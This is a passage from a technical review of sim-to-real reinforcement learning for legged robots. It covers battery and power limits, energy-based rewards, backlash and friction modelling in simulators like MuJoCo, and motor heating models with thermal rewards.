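A running policy trained with PACE reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but only about 3 on the robot. Recordings of the battery current show that the robot was slower because it repeatedly reached the battery's 32-ampere limit. At ANYmal's nominal 48 volts, this is 1,536 watts for the entire robot, less than the example joint alone draws at its corner speed. The identification data could not have revealed this limit because the legs swung freely at no more than 2 Hz, which takes little power. Bjelonic and colleagues leave modelling bus voltage and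 current limits to future work, so nobody has yet shown how fast ANYmal would run after training with the 32-ampere limit.

### Cost of transport and battery charge

Engineers compare the energy use of different robots by their cost of transport, a unitless number equal to the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled. Tytan, a 52.3-kilogram robot from ETH Zurich, used 93% of a 907-watt-hour battery to walk 6.1 kilometres. Dividing that energy, 3.04 million joules, by the robot's weight of 513 newtons and by 6,100 metres gives a cost of transport of 0.97.

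Bjelonic and colleagues measured cost of transport on a 400-metre running track. They also drained the battery with the robot idle, once with the motor drives on and once with them off, to separate the energy used at idle from the energy used to move.

| Robot | Electronics | Motor drives | Locomotion | Total | Distance | Charge used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal C, earlier policy | 0.50 (assumed) | 0.24 (assumed) | 1.12 | 1.86 | 2.64 km | 79% |
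| ANYmal D, PACE | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 4.12 km | 80% |
| Tytan, PACE | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 6.10 km | 93% |

ANYmal's total fell by 32%, but the comparison is between two versions of the robot, and the air was 26°C in one test and 10°C in the other. The older robot also walked more slowly, at 0.74 metres per second instead of 0.85, so the same idle power would have accounted for about 0.85 per metre, not 0.74. That puts its locomotion cost closer to 1.0 than to 1.12, and the newer robot's 0.53 is still only about half of that. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute the saving to straighter knees, which they think the robot could adopt because the simulator was accurate enough for training without randomized dynamics.

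More than half of ANYmal D's energy goes to electronics and motor drives. No change of gait can remove that part, and the energy it uses per metre rises as the robot slows down. At half the speed, idle power alone would give an energy cost of 1.48 over the same distance, more than the robot's present total. A gait that uses less power can therefore use more energy per metre if it is slow.

A battery's voltage also falls as it empties, but hardly at all within one training episode. ANYmal D averaged 556 watts on the track, so a 20-second episode would use about 3 watt-hours, or 0.3% of the battery. Starting each episode at a different voltage is therefore enough. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* draws the voltage at random between 6.5 and 8.2 volts. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) also gives a drone's policy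 the measured voltage as an input, with a 10-second filter that smooths out brief dips. Observing the voltage had a separate benefit in that study, even though all the policies trained with a battery model.

An overheated motor can end a run before the battery runs out. Ségas and colleagues loaded a Go2 with 5 kilograms and walked it at 1 metre per second. Under a conventionally trained policy, a motor overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 kilometres. The robot walked for 174 minutes and 10 kilometres before the battery ran out when it used a policy trained to limit motor heating.

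### Energy as part of the reward

Limits on power stop a robot from doing the impossible, but they leave every possible motion free of charge. A designer can put a price on energy by subtracting power from the reward. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, with this reward at each step:

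reward = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − 0.04P − (penalties for moving sideways and turning)

Here v is the forward speed, v* the target speed and P the total mechanical power of the joints. The first term is a bonus for not having fallen.

The robot learned to walk at a target of 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, with all feet off the ground for about half of each bounce, although nothing in this reward describes a gait. The real robot used the same footfall sequences. In simulation, the learned gaits used 65%, 47% and 3% less energy per metre than a conventional controller with prescribed gaits, although that controller didn't optimize the swing of the legs for energy. Without the energy term, every policy made the robot tap its feet rapidly on the ground, a form of jitter that Fu and colleagues warn could burn out real motors.

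The energy term wasn't enough by itself. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits, and natural gaits appeared only on slightly uneven terrain. A single policy trained directly for all speeds learned only the walk and the trot. To get all three gaits, the team had to train one policy per speed and then use those three to train the combined one.

Fu and colleagues count only mechanical power, so their reward doesn't penalise holding a deep crouch. Bjelonic and colleagues' later energy term adds the winding losses and counts only part of the braking energy as recovered. With this term, four reward terms were enough to train their walking policies: speed tracking, energy, collisions and foot impact speed. Penalising winding heat favours straighter legs, which need less knee torque to carry the same weight. Ségas and colleagues' robot adopted a taller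 stance for this reason, without any reward for body height.

### How an energy penalty teaches a robot to stand still

A robot uses the least energy when it stands still, so an energy penalty can discourage it from walking. In Fu and colleagues' reward, a robot standing still uses no mechanical power and scores 20v* − 20v* = 0, where v* is the target speed. A robot walking straight at that speed scores 20v* − 0.04P, where P is its mechanical power. Walking therefore scores higher only if the energy used per metre, P/v*, is below 20/0.04 = 500 joules. For a 12-kilogram robot, this limit corresponds to a mechanical cost of transport of 4.2.

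If the paper's unlabelled energy figures are in joules, the three learned gaits needed about 31, 41 and 91 joules per metre, so walking was clearly worthwhile. But with a penalty weight of 1 instead of 0.04, the threshold would drop to 20 joules per metre, less than any of the three gaits needed. Standing still would then be the best policy, and longer training would only bring the robot closer to it.

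Even with a suitable weight on the energy penalty, a robot can get stuck standing still. Early in training it thrashes, which uses a lot of power and gains little speed, so the easiest way to improve at first is to stop moving. Fu and colleagues' robot learned to stand still by around epoch 500 of 15,000 and only then began to walk. With sparse rewards, some of Seyde and colleagues' policies never got past standing still.

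Bjelonic and colleagues avoid this problem by introducing the energy penalty gradually. It reaches half its full weight after about 500 training iterations and three quarters after 1,000, by which time the robot has usually found some way to walk. They also divide the penalty by 1 + v², where v is the commanded speed, because losses grow roughly with the square of speed. Without this correction, a weight that suits slow walking could make the penalty for fast running outweigh the reward.

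Introducing the penalty gradually doesn't help if its final weight is too large. Ségas and colleagues found that 0.0003 was the largest penalty weight on squared torque at which policies still learned to walk on all their terrains, including stairs. Such a limit applies only to one robot and one set of rewards, so a designer has to find it again after changing either. Calculating a motionless robot's score before training takes a few minutes and reveals the worst choices of weight.

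## Modelling backlash, static friction and flexible transmissions

A motor with enough voltage and power can still fail to make a small joint movement, because its torque passes through a gearbox. The gear teeth have play and friction, and the parts they connect bend. These effects hardly matter in a jump, but a robot relies on small corrections to stand, balance or place its feet. In a simulator with a rigid, frictionless transmission, every correction moves the joint, including those that might not move the real one.

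### One angle for two moving parts

A rigid-body simulator normally stores one angle per joint and assumes that the motor has turned by exactly that angle times the gear ratio. In a real joint, the two can differ. Let q be the joint's angle and θ the motor's angle divided by the gear ratio. Then

J_m θ″ = τ − τ_f − τ_g

J_q q″ = τ_g + τ_e

J_m is the rotor's inertia reflected to the joint, and J_q is the link's inertia. τ is the motor torque after gearing, τ_f is the torque lost to friction, τ_g is the torque the gearbox transmits, and τ_e is any external torque, such as gravity. A rigid-body simulator sets θ equal to q and adds the two equations, which cancels τ_g. The sum can still include the rotor's inertia, which a 100:1 gearbox multiplies by 10,000, but the motor can no longer move while the joint stands still.

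| Effect | Equation | What a policy can rely on if the simulator omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | τ_g = k(θ − q) | Torque that reverses instantly |
| Backlash with a gap g | τ_g = 0 while θ − q is between −g/2 and g/2 | Corrections smaller than the gap |
| Static friction | No motion while the size of τ + τ_e is below the breakaway torque | Corrections with very little torque |
| Load-dependent friction | τ_f grows with the torque on the gears | Fine adjustments of a leg that carries weight |

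Flexibility is the simplest of these effects. Suppose a transmission has a stiffness of 1,000 newton-metres per radian, with a link inertia of 0.5 kg·m² and a rotor inertia of 0.05 kg·m². A torque of 36 newton-metres twists it by 2°, so the motor has to turn 4° relative to the joint to reverse that torque. The two inertias also oscillate against each other at about 24 Hz. A policy that sends 50 commands a second can jitter at up to 25 Hz, which is fast enough to excite this resonance. A rigid simulator doesn't have the resonance.

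### How backlash makes a joint hunt

A hip joint with 1° of backlash lets the foot of a half-metre leg move almost 9 millimetres while the motor is still. If the motor reverses by 0.3°, the foot moves 2.6 millimetres in a simulator without backlash, but the real foot may not move at all. Backlash matters less while a leg carries a steady load, because the load presses the gear teeth together on one side. It matters most when the torque changes sign, as it often does when a robot balances or swings a leg.

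Feedback can turn the gap into a lasting oscillation, which control engineers call a limit cycle. Suppose a sensor measures the joint's error e, and the controller sets the motor's speed to

θ′ = −20e − 100 ∫e dt

The integral term makes the controller push harder the longer an error lasts. Without backlash, the joint settles on its target in under a second. If there is a gap between the gear teeth, and enough friction to hold the joint still while the teeth are apart, a joint that stops slightly past its target stays there while the motor reverses and crosses the gap. The error doesn't shrink during the crossing, so the motor keeps speeding up. When the teeth meet, the motor is turning fast enough to push the joint past the target on the other side.

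Overshoots that are large compared with the gap shrink with each swing, and very small ones grow, until the joint settles into a steady oscillation. Solving the equations gives a swing of about 9.5% of the gap to each side, repeated every 1.2 seconds. With a 1° gap, the joint swings about 0.1° each way indefinitely, while the motor travels back and forth through 1.2° and the teeth collide twice per cycle. A policy that adds each new correction to its previous command behaves much like the integral term, and training on rigid joints does not teach it to stop this oscillation.

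### Building the gap in a simulator

In MuJoCo, a user can model backlash with two hinges on the same axis, which Google DeepMind calls a dual-joint decomposition. The motor drives the first hinge. The second has no motor, and its joint limits let it turn only through the width of the gap. The link's angle is the sum of the two hinge angles. When the motor reverses, the second hinge moves from one stop to the other, and the motor applies no torque to the link until it arrives. *Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025) used a limited virtual joint of this kind to add backlash to a simulated pendulum.

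The first hinge needs the rotor's inertia. Without it, the two hinges could turn in opposite directions without moving any mass, and the simulator would have to invert a matrix with rows (J_q, J_q) and (J_q, J_q), which has determinant zero. Adding J_m to the first entry makes the determinant J_m J_q. If the robot's encoder sits on the motor, the policy should observe only the first hinge's angle, because the sum of the two hinge angles would reveal the link's position inside the gap.

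The extra hinge adds a degree of freedom for every joint. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation, which keeps one hinge and shifts the measured angle toward the side on which the motor is pushing. The policy then learns to handle angle readings that depend on the direction of torque. But the simulated link still receives torque at every moment, so this method can't reproduce the collisions or the delay in crossing the gap.

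### Robots trained with backlash

BRUCE is a child-sized humanoid whose motors drive its legs through linkages with several unmotorised joints. Tanaka, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation*, simulated these linkages in full. MuJoCo holds the parts of a linkage together with virtual springs and dampers, and they made these weak inside a small deadband and stiff beyond it. Simulating all the linkages made each time step take only 3.4% longer to compute.

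Policies trained without this play and compliance tended to fail on the real robot when it tipped backward. BRUCE has short heels, and the give in its joints limits how hard they can press on the ground, so a policy trained without that give waits too long to step. Policies trained with both lifted a foot and stepped earlier. The explanation is convincing, but Tanaka and colleagues describe the difference only in words, without trial counts, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of backlash and compliance.

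Play adds up along the body of a salamander robot. In *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot*, Tian, Fu and colleagues (2026) added two unmotorised hinges with 4° of rotation to the simulated robot wherever the front or back legs join the spine. Without them, the simulator overestimated how high the front feet lift. A 4° tilt at such a hinge lowers a foot 10 centimetres away by 7 millimetres, a third of the height variation in the robot's easiest rough terrain. The reward compares foot height with a reference curve, so a policy could earn it in the rigid simulator with steps that are too low on the real robot.

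Tian and colleagues chose the 4° of backlash by comparing simulated and real motion, so the better match afterwards is partly a result of fitting. The trained robot walked at 0.23 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.3, but they report no policy trained without the backlash, so its effect on walking is unknown.

The most detailed measurements come from a test bench for car powertrains. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) used a linear motor to drive three connected masses with an adjustable gap between them. It compared three controllers: a conventional one designed from a linear model without backlash, a learned policy, and the sum of the two. Training varied the gap from 2.5 to 7.5 millimetres and the masses and damping by 50% either way. The table gives the tracking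 error on the real bench, averaged over five training runs for the controllers that involve learning. The reference motions differ between the two columns, so only numbers within a column are comparable.

| Controller | 5 mm gap | 7.5 mm gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.739 | 1.119 |
| Learned policy alone | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| Conventional controller alone | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Both together | 0.234 | 0.361 |

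Adding the learned policy to the conventional controller reduced the error by 11% with the smaller gap but by only 2% with the larger one. The recordings show that when the gap opened, the learned policy pushed against the conventional controller and slowed the motor, so the parts met more gently. The motor still overshot more than in simulation. Yonezawa and colleagues think this may come from motor friction and nonlinear springs, which their simulator left out.

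Shaking on hardware may have causes other than backlash. *SLIM* (2025) describes a four-legged robot with an arm that sometimes shook violently when it stopped walking, which rarely happened in simulation. The simulator did not model backlash, but hiding the arm's commands from the walking policy removed most of the shaking, so backlash was probably not the only cause.

### From Coulomb to LuGre friction

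Coulomb's model gives dry friction a constant size τ_c and points it against the motion:

friction = −τ_c sgn(ω)

Here ω is the joint's speed. The formula doesn't usefully describe a joint at rest, which is when friction does most to block small corrections. Suppose a knee with a position gain of 80 newton-metres per radian needs 2 newton-metres to start moving. If it is resting on its target, it won't respond to a change of target smaller than 2/80 = 0.025 radians, or 1.4°. In a frictionless simulator, a policy can learn to balance with corrections of half a degree. On the robot, the knee won't move until the error is almost three times as large, and by then the robot may be falling.

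The formula also causes trouble in a program with finite time steps. Take a joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m², 2 newton-metres of friction and a speed of 0.001 rad/s. In a 2-millisecond step, friction changes the speed by 0.008 rad/s, so the joint reverses instead of stopping, and it reverses again in the next step. Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators*, avoid this by treating friction as a budget. At each step they compute the torque that would bring the joint exactly to rest,

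τ_stop = −(J ω/Δt + τ + τ_e)

and apply as much of it as the budget allows. With no other torque, stopping the joint takes only 0.25 newton-metres, so it stops and stays still.

Friction is usually higher at rest than in slow motion, and engineers call the drop between them the Stribeck effect. A common formula is

g(ω) = τ_c + (τ_s − τ_c) e^(−(ω/ω_s)²)

where τ_s is the friction at rest and ω_s sets how quickly it falls. If the knee's friction drops from 2 to 1.2 newton-metres and its target creeps forward, the knee waits until the error reaches 0.025 radians, then jumps by up to 0.02 radians, sticks and waits again. This stick-slip motion can rule out slow, smooth movements that work perfectly in a simulator with constant friction.

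Dahl's model describes what happens just before a joint slips. It treats the microscopic contact points as bristles and tracks their average bending z:

z′ = ω − (σ₀/τ_c)|ω|z, with friction = −σ₀z

For very small movements, friction acts as a spring of stiffness σ₀. In steady motion z settles at τ_c/σ₀ and the model gives Coulomb friction again. With σ₀ at 100,000 newton-metres per radian and τ_c at 1 newton-metre, the bristles bend by only 0.00001 radians. Dahl's model has no Stribeck drop and therefore can't produce stick-slip. The LuGre model replaces τ_c with g(ω) and adds two kinds of damping:

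z′ = ω − σ₀|ω|z/g(ω), with friction = −(σ₀z + σ₁z′ + σ₂ω)

Explicit Euler integration multiplies the old bending by 1 − σ₀|ω|Δt/g in each step. The result stays bounded only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so Δt must be below 2g/(σ₀|ω|). When g is 1 newton-metre, the limit at 10 rad/s is the two microseconds mentioned earlier, and a 2-millisecond step would multiply the bending by −1,999. At 0.01 rad/s the limit is a thousand times longer, so a simulation can be stable while a joint creeps and become unstable when the joint speeds up.

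MuJoCo's exact solution assumes that the speed is constant during the step, which makes the equation for z linear. Writing a for −σ₀|ω|/g, the update is

z_new = e^(aΔt) z + ω(e^(aΔt) − 1)/a

In the same example, e^(aΔt) is practically zero, so the bending goes straight to 0.00001 radians and the friction to 1 newton-metre, as it should. The update is stable for any step size.

That guarantee covers only the bristle equation. The bristles also act as a spring on the joint. With an inertia of 0.0145 kg·m², this spring oscillates with a period of 2.4 milliseconds, which a 2-millisecond step can't resolve. More damping σ₁ would reduce the oscillation, but Google DeepMind notes that LuGre friction is guaranteed to dissipate energy only if σ₂ exceeds σ₁(τ_s − τ_c)/τ_c. Critical damping here requires a σ₁ of about 76. If static friction τ_s is 1.5 times τ_c, σ₂ would then have to exceed 38 newton-metre-seconds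 per radian, hundreds of times the viscous friction of a typical leg joint. If the condition isn't met, the friction model may be able to supply energy, which an optimizer might exploit.

### Friction that grows with load

Gear teeth press harder against each other when they transmit more torque, so they also rub harder. The simplest of Duclusaud and colleagues' load-dependent models sets the friction budget to

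K_v|ω| + K_c + K_l|τ − τ_e|

When a motor holds up a weight, τ and τ_e have opposite signs, so the last term adds their magnitudes. With K_l at 0.03, holding a load of 20 newton-metres adds 1.2 newton-metres of friction. A simulator with constant friction therefore makes the legs that carry the robot too easy to move. It can also make them harder to hold still, because real friction carries part of a static load.

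The team compared six friction models, from plain Coulomb and viscous friction to one with 11 parameters, on two servos with ordinary gears and two with harmonic drives, which use a flexible toothed ring. They mounted each servo on a pendulum, varied the weight and the gains, and recorded about 100 six-second motions, including slow lifting and lowering to reveal static friction. They fitted each model to 75% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The best model for each servo cut the average angle error by factors of 2.9, 2.0, 2.3 and 1.5 compared with the plain Coulomb and viscous model.

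More parameters didn't always help. For one harmonic drive, no model clearly improved on the three-parameter formula above. On a two-joint arm built from the ordinary servos, a seven-parameter model that adds the Stribeck effect more than halved the error. A nine-parameter model that had done better on the pendulum did worse on the arm, probably because of overfitting. MuJoCo's built-in friction doesn't depend on load, but a user can update its friction values at every step, using the external torque from the step before. The experiments measured how well the simulator predicts motion. Duclusaud and colleagues didn't train any policies, and they left out temperature, which also changes friction.

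Formulas work less well when friction depends on the robot's whole posture. For a robot arm with air-powered muscles and tendons, *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* found that a formula with 37 fitted parameters was substantially less accurate than a neural network.

### A walking robot with tight seals

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* tested how static friction affects a learned gait on Lenovo's Saturn Lite, a 32-kilogram, six-legged robot with waterproof joints. Static friction in the lower-leg joints averaged 0.44 newton-metres, which was less than 1% of the joints' maximum torque but nine times the friction in the Unitree Go1. Removing the sealing rings reduced it by 70%.

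The researchers trained policies in three ways and ran them on the robot:

| Training | Flat ground | Stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized dynamics without static friction | Walked backward, fell when walking forward | Not reported |
| Neural network trained on recordings of backward walking | Walked forward unsteadily | Failed |
| Randomized dynamics with static friction | Walked stably | Succeeded |

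The measured friction may seem too small to make a robot fall, possibly because the researchers measured it without load. If friction in these gears grows with load, as it did in Duclusaud and colleagues' servos, it was higher when the joints carried the robot's weight. The study covers one robot and reports no trial counts, but the same training method without static friction succeeded in a second simulator, so a simple programming mistake is unlikely.

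Adding the friction made training harder. When the researchers put the measured value straight into the simulator, the robot learned to stand still. They suspect that friction filtered out most of the policy's early random commands, so the robot rarely moved enough for the policy to learn from it. Raising the friction gradually produced a walking policy, but the real robot jittered so badly that it could hardly stand. The researchers succeeded by drawing the friction at random between zero and 1.2 times the measured value. Some simulated robots then had almost no friction and could learn to walk early, while others had friction close to the real robot's.

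### Measuring play and breakaway torque

To measure backlash, an engineer can lock the motor and push the link gently one way and then the other. The backlash is the angle the link travels before it meets resistance. Pushing harder bends the transmission, and the slope of torque against angle gives its stiffness. Datasheets list backlash in arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), but usually for a new gearbox alone. The link's attachment adds more play, and wear increases the backlash.

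To measure breakaway torque, the engineer slowly raises the motor's torque from zero until the joint moves, then repeats this in the other direction. Half the difference between the two signed torques is the friction, and their average is the torque that balances gravity. The engineer needs to repeat the measurement at several angles and after different waiting times, because surfaces that have rested longer can stick harder.

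Duclusaud and colleagues describe a test that also shows how load affects friction. A pendulum's motor applies a constant torque while a person moves the arm by hand to find the lowest and highest positions where it stays put. If the motor applies 10 newton-metres and the arm stays put wherever the torque from gravity is between 8.8 and 11.2 newton-metres, friction is about 1.2 newton-metres. Repeating the test with more torque shows how friction grows. Saturn Lite's developers instead moved the unloaded joints in sine waves and fitted inertia, viscous drag and static friction to the motion, much as PACE does for a whole robot.

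### Making the joint behave like the simulation

*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulator simple and changes the robot's motor controllers instead. Policies train in simulation on joints that respond to a target angle like an ideal spring and damper. On the robot, a controller in each joint computes how that ideal joint would move and makes the real joint follow.

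The controller has two paths. A feedforward path uses a rough motor model to compute the torque that should produce the ideal motion. A feedback path corrects whatever error remains. If r is the target, F the ideal response, P the real joint, K the feedback and d a disturbance such as friction, the joint's angle is

y = (1 + ΔP/(1 + PK)) F r + P/(1 + PK) d

ΔP is the relative error of the motor model. If PK is 20, a model error of 50% changes the motion by only 0.5/21, or 2.4%. A further component, the disturbance observer, estimates friction and load by comparing the motor's torque with the motion it produces, then cancels their effect.

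Yamamori and colleagues tested this on servos with 99:1 gearing. In a slow 20° swing, the average deviation from the ideal motion was 0.0018 radians, compared with 0.049 for the factory controller. When a seven-joint arm traced a figure eight, its hand's deviation fell from 37 millimetres to 1.3. Much of that gain came from replacing the factory controller, since a simple hand-tuned one reduced the deviation to 4.7 millimetres. A humanoid also walked forward and a wheeled robot climbed a slope, but the paper gives no success rates for either.

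The approach suits strongly geared joints, where the rotor's inertia outweighs the changes in inertia caused by the robot's posture. Yamamori and colleagues say their assumption of constant inertia fails for lightly geared motors, which most fast-running robots use. Strong feedback can also cause new problems in a joint with more play, because their controller includes an integral term like the one that made the joint oscillate across its gap.

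Compensating for friction also uses torque. If a motor can deliver 36 newton-metres and uses 2 to overcome friction, it has 34 left for the task. The single-joint test peaked at about 0.9 rad/s, far too slow to show what happens when back-EMF leaves a motor with too little voltage. Yamamori and colleagues limit the current in their controller and state that the method works only while the motor can follow the ideal motion. If that motion requires 40 newton-metres at a speed where the motor can produce only 10, the joint falls behind, and stronger feedback can't help because the motor is already at its limit. A simulator used with this method can leave out much of the friction, but it still needs the motor's torque-speed envelope.

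## Modelling motor heat that builds up over many episodes

A motor that stays within its torque-speed envelope can still overheat, because it may produce heat faster than the heat can escape. Temperature is a cumulative hardware state, meaning that it carries over from one task to the next, like battery charge or fatigue damage. If the simulator doesn't track temperature, or returns it to room temperature at each reset, a 20-second episode never includes the shutdown that a gait would cause half an hour later, so training doesn't penalize the policy for overheating the motor.

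### The heat balance of one motor

The simplest thermal model treats the motor as a single lump with one temperature T. Google DeepMind gives the equation, which in slightly rearranged form is

C T′ = P − (T − T_a)/R_T

C is the heat capacity in joules per degree, P is the heat produced in watts, and T_a is the temperature of the surroundings. The thermal resistance R_T is how many degrees warmer than its surroundings the motor must be to lose one watt. Under steady heating, the motor's temperature approaches T_a + R_T P, covering 63% of the difference in one time constant, R_T C.

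Most of the heat comes from the winding's electrical resistance and grows with the square of the torque:

P = kτ²(1 + α(T − 25))

Here k is the heating coefficient at 25°C, and α is the fractional rise in resistance per degree, about 0.0039 for copper. A drive that holds torque constant must also hold current constant, so the motor generates heat faster as it gets hotter. At 85°C, the same torque produces 24% more heat than at 25°C.

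Engineers use the root-mean-square (RMS) torque, the square root of the time-averaged squared torque, to estimate motor heating because average torque is a poor guide. A motor that delivers 20 newton-metres for a quarter of the time and none otherwise averages 5 newton-metres, but it heats as much as one that holds 10 continuously. The RMS torque is 10 newton-metres in both cases.

For the Unitree Go2, Ségas and colleagues found k = 0.494 watts per square newton-metre and C = 421 joules per degree. At 10 newton-metres RMS, a hip or thigh motor produces 49.4 watts of heat. Over a 20-second episode, that adds up to 988 joules and warms the motor by about 2.3°C. With no cooling and constant resistance, the motor would gain 60°C in about 8.5 minutes. The robot shuts down when any motor reaches roughly 86°C.

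Cooling limits the torque that a motor can sustain. According to the same fit, a front hip motor on a Go2 walking at 1 metre per second loses about 0.27 watts for each degree it is above the temperature of the air and parts around it, which gives it a time constant of about 26 minutes. At 86°C, with everything around it at 25°C, it loses 16.6 watts. The actuator produces 1.9 watts of that heat even when idle, and the hot winding has 24% more resistance, so the hip can sustain at most 4.9 newton-metres RMS. The real limit is lower because the neighbouring parts also warm up.

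Thermal derating protects a hot motor by reducing its current. Google DeepMind describes a typical rule that allows the full rated current up to one temperature and a lower safe current above a second temperature, with a smooth transition between them. Suppose the earlier example motor, with its 9:1 gearing, may use 40 amperes up to 80°C and 10 amperes above 100°C. At 90°C, a symmetric transition allows 25 amperes, which reduces the joint's maximum torque from 36 newton-metres to 22.5. A policy trained only with cold motors may depend on torque that the hot motor can't produce.

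MuJoCo's dcmotor doesn't include derating, so users have to lower the torque limit in their own code as the motor heats up. The actuator stores temperature as a rise above the surroundings. If this value is reset to zero between episodes, every episode starts with the motor at the temperature of its surroundings, even with the thermal model switched on.

### From one motor to twelve

Motors in a compact leg also heat each other. Ségas and colleagues model the Go2 as 13 connected lumps, one for each motor and one for the body. Each motor gains heat from its winding, from friction and from its idle electronics. It loses heat to the air, to neighbouring motors and in most cases to the body. Walking faster improves cooling, though less for the rear legs, which the front legs partly shield from the airflow. The strongest link is between the thigh and calf motors, which sit side by side. Leaving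 out this link made the predictions much worse.

Temperature recordings alone can't determine the model's 22 parameters, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and conductance leaves the predicted temperatures unchanged. Ségas and colleagues therefore took the idle power and the winding coefficients from their electrical measurements and fitted the other 19 parameters to temperatures from two runs of more than four hours each. When they fitted all 22 to temperature alone, the estimated idle power was 18 watts, although the robot draws 44.

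On 12 test runs not used to build the model, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.97°C over all motors and 0.85°C for the hottest one. Including nine more runs used only to choose the model's structure, no run had an error above 1.25°C over the twelve motors. The 21 runs included a second robot, learned gaits and payloads of up to 10 kilograms. All were indoors, so the model's accuracy in wind or direct sunlight is unknown.

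### Why the hottest motor matters

A robot stops when one motor overheats, even if the other eleven are cool. The gait it can sustain longest may therefore produce more total heat but spread it more evenly among the motors. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) found such a gait for the Go2-W, a version of the Go2 with wheels instead of feet, in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*.

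The wheels can't steer. When the robot drove straight ahead under the manufacturer's controller, its legs gradually spread outward and friction between the wheels and the ground kept them there, so the hip motors had to produce more and more torque. Matsuzawa and colleagues trained a policy that periodically lifts the feet so that the legs return to their original position. They compared both controllers at 1 metre per second and an air temperature of about 28°C. The table gives the average squared torque per motor, in square newton-metres.

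| Controller | Hip | Thigh | Calf | Wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 20.5 | 2.7 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 40.3 |
| Learned, with foot lifting | 7.8 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 1.1 | 46.3 |

Under the manufacturer's controller, the hottest motor reached 84°C after 34 minutes and the robot shut down. With foot lifting, the hottest motor levelled off at around 60°C, and the robot was still running when the test ended after 51 minutes. Total squared torque was 15% higher with foot lifting, so if the motors have similar windings, a penalty on total winding heat would have favoured the gait that overheated.

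The hip motors cool poorly because they sit inside the body. In Ségas and colleagues' model of the ordinary Go2, a hip motor loses less than half as much heat to the air per degree of temperature difference as a thigh motor. Under the manufacturer's controller, the RMS hip torque is 4.5 newton-metres, just below the optimistic limit of 4.9 calculated above for a similar robot.

Matsuzawa and colleagues worked out why the robot's hips were overheating, then changed the terrain, the ground friction and the rewards to encourage foot lifting. They didn't simulate temperature. Their policy for stairs still concentrates heat in the hips, so the robot uses it only for short stretches. An engineer who can't identify the cause of overheating so easily needs a training signal based on heat itself.

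### Why a temperature variable isn't enough

Suppose a Go2 can walk with either of two gaits, one requiring 4 newton-metres RMS of torque in a front hip and the other 5. In surroundings at 25°C, the one-lump model predicts that the motor will settle at 66°C with the first gait and 89°C with the second, and only the second causes a shutdown. But if the motor starts cold, the temperatures differ by only 0.2°C after a 20-second episode. A penalty on temperature would hardly distinguish the gaits, because random differences in terrain, payload and starting temperature affect the score far more.

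Carrying motor temperatures over between episodes would let the policy train with hot motors, but it wouldn't solve the credit-assignment problem, which is the task of working out which commands led to a later reward. The penalty would fall mainly on the episode in which the motor crossed the temperature limit, not on the dozens of episodes that warmed it up.

Hour-long episodes wouldn't help much either, even if a team could run them, because training normally discounts later rewards. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step and 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts for 37% of its value, and a shutdown 19 minutes away counts for practically nothing. A useful thermal reward therefore has to depend on something that changes as soon as the torque does. Researchers have used two such quantities, the rate of heating and the temperature at which the motor will eventually settle.

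### Limiting the rate of heating

A control barrier function turns a limit on a slowly changing quantity into a limit on its rate of change. For a motor, it is the remaining margin h = T_max − T, which must not fall below zero. The barrier condition is

h′ + γh ≥ 0, or equivalently T′ ≤ γ(T_max − T)

where γ is a positive constant. A motor far below its limit may heat quickly, one close to the limit may heat only slowly, and one at the limit may not heat at all. If a motor starts below the limit and always satisfies the condition, its margin shrinks no faster than e^(−γt) and so never reaches zero.

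*Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a walking Disney snowman robot 89 centimetres tall. Small motors in its slim neck hold up a heavy head inside a costume that traps heat. The policy receives the motor temperatures as inputs. At each step, the reward subtracts the amount by which a neck motor's heating rate exceeds the barrier's limit. Because this is a penalty, the policy can still exceed the limit if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere.

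They fitted a one-lump model to 20 minutes of recordings:

T′ = −0.038(T − 43.9) + 0.377τ²

On a further ten minutes of data, its average error was 1.9°C. They set T_max to 80°C and γ to 0.312. The motor may then heat by 3.1°C per second at 70°C but by only 0.3°C per second at 79°C. At 85°C, the highest temperature used in training, it has to cool by 1.6°C per second. That is exactly how fast the model cools with no torque at all, so the condition never demands the impossible. (These rates assume that the constants are per second, which fits the speed at which the real motor heated.)

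Müller and colleagues had the robot look upward while slowly turning its head. With a policy trained without the thermal reward, the neck motor reached 100°C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the test to protect it. With the reward, the motor heated much more slowly. As it approached 80°C, the policy brought the head closer to horizontal, which took more torque at first but less afterwards. In the last minute of a one-hour run, the motor averaged 77.3°C and the joints were off their target angles by an average of 0.14 radians (8°).

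The neck was an easier case than a leg because it can heat up considerably within one episode. Its fitted time constant is only about 26 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for the Go2's hip.

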